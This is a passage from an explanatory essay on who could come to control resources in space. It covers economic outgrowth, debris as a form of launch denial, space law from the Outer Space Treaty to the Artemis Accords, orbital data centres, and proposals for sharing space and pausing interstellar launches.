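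Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. It would need to produce more than half, which Forethought thinks AI could enable it to do. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Copying by other countries is a bigger obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. To prevent such copying, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did all the research, because no human staff would know the secrets. That seems plausible for software kept inside a data centre, but anyone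 who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard to keep its technology to itself. Forethought is less sure that space would change the outcome. If two countries with 60 and 40 percent of the world's output started together and grew equally fast, they would end up with the same shares of the Sun's power. Taking resources in space could therefore make an existing lead permanent, but it would create one only if a small advantage brought a much larger share, as in the bottom row of the table.

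A leader might also try to keep others on Earth by filling the orbits above it with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. A rocket crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and the current risk is about 5 fatal collisions per 10 million launches. If those orbits became 500,000 times as dangerous, the expected number would be 0.25 per launch, and e^(−0.25), or 78 percent, of rockets would still get through. Rivals would need about 28 percent more launches, which would be expensive but would not keep them on Earth. The leader could do more damage by releasing thousands of tonnes of fine particles, but shielding would help, and it would be hard to launch that much quickly or secretly.

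Other countries could also attack the leader or refuse to trade with it. Stone suggests that a company might disguise an attempt to capture the Sun's energy as asteroid mining, but he is only about 20 percent confident that this would work, and even then only briefly. The leader would therefore probably stay ahead only if its industry doubled within months and other countries failed to respond in time.

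The first mover could be a company. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) explains that reusing rockets, learning from each flight and making parts in-house give the largest launch company an advantage that grows with its size. The paper compares SpaceX with the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. The British government was eventually able to take over the company's territory because the company still depended on Britain. A company whose factories in space made everything they needed would be harder to control.

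### What the law says

The Space Review points out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was written when people assumed that governments would run everything in space. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. But Article I lets every country explore and use space freely.

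Lawyers disagree about whether mining counts as free use or as appropriation. Supporters of the free-use view compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the water. The comparison is weaker for an asteroid because ore, unlike fish, does not replenish. A company that mined an entire asteroid would own all of its material without claiming the asteroid itself.

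The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requires its members to set up an international system to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. The major space powers never joined the agreement.

The United States then made its own rules in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, which lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies. The act also disclaims US sovereignty over those bodies. An American company can therefore own a tonne of lunar ice but not the crater it came from. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws to attract space companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*.

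The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, apply a similar principle internationally. Under the accords, extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than 40 countries have now signed, though the accords are not legally binding. They also provide for temporary "safety zones", where countries should coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. Georgia Tech describes the worry that a country could use such protection to keep others away from valuable sites, which could include the best ice on the Moon.

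Russia and China defend space as common property, according to The Guardian (2025), and are planning a lunar programme with its own rules. But the dispute is mostly about minerals. A company that put solar panels around the Sun would not mine ore or claim land, and Stone thinks current law would let it collect as much of the Sun's energy as it could.

### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres. About 12,000 satellites were operating in mid-2025. If each new one supplied 100 kilowatts, together they would supply 100 gigawatts, about half a percent of the energy humanity uses today. The filing doesn't show that SpaceX can build the satellites or run them at a profit. Google has announced a similar project and plans to launch two test satellites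 by early 2027.

Even a million such satellites would capture a negligible share of the Sun's output, but they would use good orbits and radio frequencies, which are limited. ICAAD's *Equity in Space Governance* raises the question of whether early users can secure these before other nations can take part. An American regulator is considering a request for orbits that pass over many other countries, so first come, first served could become normal practice long before asteroid mining begins.

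### Ways to divide space

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill calls the likely default "seizers keepers", meaning that whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. Nadolny's *Who Will Own the Future?* (2026) argues that large-scale mining and settlement will not happen while international law does not address private property. An optimist would agree that few investors will pay to reach an asteroid if somebody else can take the ore. This is a good reason to let miners keep what they dig up, but it does not justify giving one company much of the Sun's energy, because a tiny share would repay its investment many times over. A cautious reader would add that "seizers keepers" rewards whoever takes the most risks to get there first.

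Countries could instead agree on shares before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two rivals are competing for a billion times the resources each has now, and each tenfold increase adds one unit of wellbeing. The winner of a race would gain 9 units and the loser nothing, while an even split would give each of them 8.7. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect 8.1 units from racing (0.9 × 9), so it should prefer the split. But if its leaders valued every extra star as much as the first, they would demand about 90 percent of the resources.

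An optimist could accept sharing if companies kept enough profit to make space industry worthwhile, and a cautious reader would like it because sharing removes much of the reason to race. The shares would be hard to set. MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal amount, whether future generations and digital minds should count, and how many star systems to leave as nature reserves. People who valued different things could trade their shares later, but somebody would first have to decide who received them. The United States already leads in rockets, so it may see little need to bargain over asteroids. Distant stars may be easier to agree on, since 80,000 Hours expects governments to care little about gains so far in the future and to be more willing to compromise.

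MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. That threshold would be a little over $1 trillion today. 80,000 Hours cites an investment bank's forecast that the private space industry will pass $1 trillion by 2040, so ordinary satellite services might trigger the rules before anyone has mined anything in space. A better measure would count only materials and energy from beyond Earth's orbit.

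An optimist would lose nothing under this plan while space industry stayed small, but a cautious reader would worry that the rules might start too late. A space economy 1 percent the size of Earth's would match it in fewer than seven doublings. That would take less than seven years if it doubled every year, and about 20 months if it doubled every three months. Countries would therefore have to write the rules before reaching the threshold.

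MacAskill would have such laws expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renewed them. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began in 1964 under interim agreements, and he thinks this helped persuade other countries to join. But Phenomenal World (2026) describes how the United States, as the largest investor, set Intelsat's agenda and used the organisation to turn claims to orbits into internationally recognised access. Temporary rules can still give a lasting advantage to whoever is in charge while they apply.

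Of these measures, a halt to interstellar launches would sacrifice the least now, because nobody is ready to launch and each year's delay puts very few galaxies out of reach. MacAskill suggests that new space laws forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for science. A cautious reader would strongly favour this, since a probe that copies itself may be impossible to recall. An optimist who mainly wants cures and abundance on Earth would lose nothing, but one who wants to settle the galaxy might fear that a single government could block settlement forever. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimous consent would reduce that danger. The halt would also need a rule for the Sun's energy, because anyone who controlled most of it could ignore the ban.

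### Whether it is too early, and whether anyone could enforce the rules

The Guardian points out that nobody has a viable business model for mining in space and selling the results on Earth. 80,000 Hours adds that later decisions could undo the effect of early rules, and that people may understand the problem better by then. These are good reasons not to write a detailed property code for the galaxy now. They are much weaker reasons against rules that expire or only delay irreversible steps, because such rules leave the decision to people who will know more. Waiting could also leave too little time to make rules, since MacAskill expects that governments may have only a few years between realising that large-scale settlement is coming and seeing it begin.

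Enforcement would be easiest at the start, when everything a space company uses has to leave Earth on a rocket that other countries can see. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their own companies in space. A government can refuse a launch licence and, as a major customer, set terms in its contracts. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge reports a proposal that the United States write conditions about competition into its space contracts and keep other launch providers in business before it depends on just one. These methods would stop working once a company could make its own fuel, robots and chips in space.

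They would also do little against a government that decided to break the rules. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to give up an asteroid, so each would probably comply only while it expected the other to do the same. Still, a clear rule would make it harder for a government to present seizing the Sun's energy as ordinary business. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if such a seizure plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.
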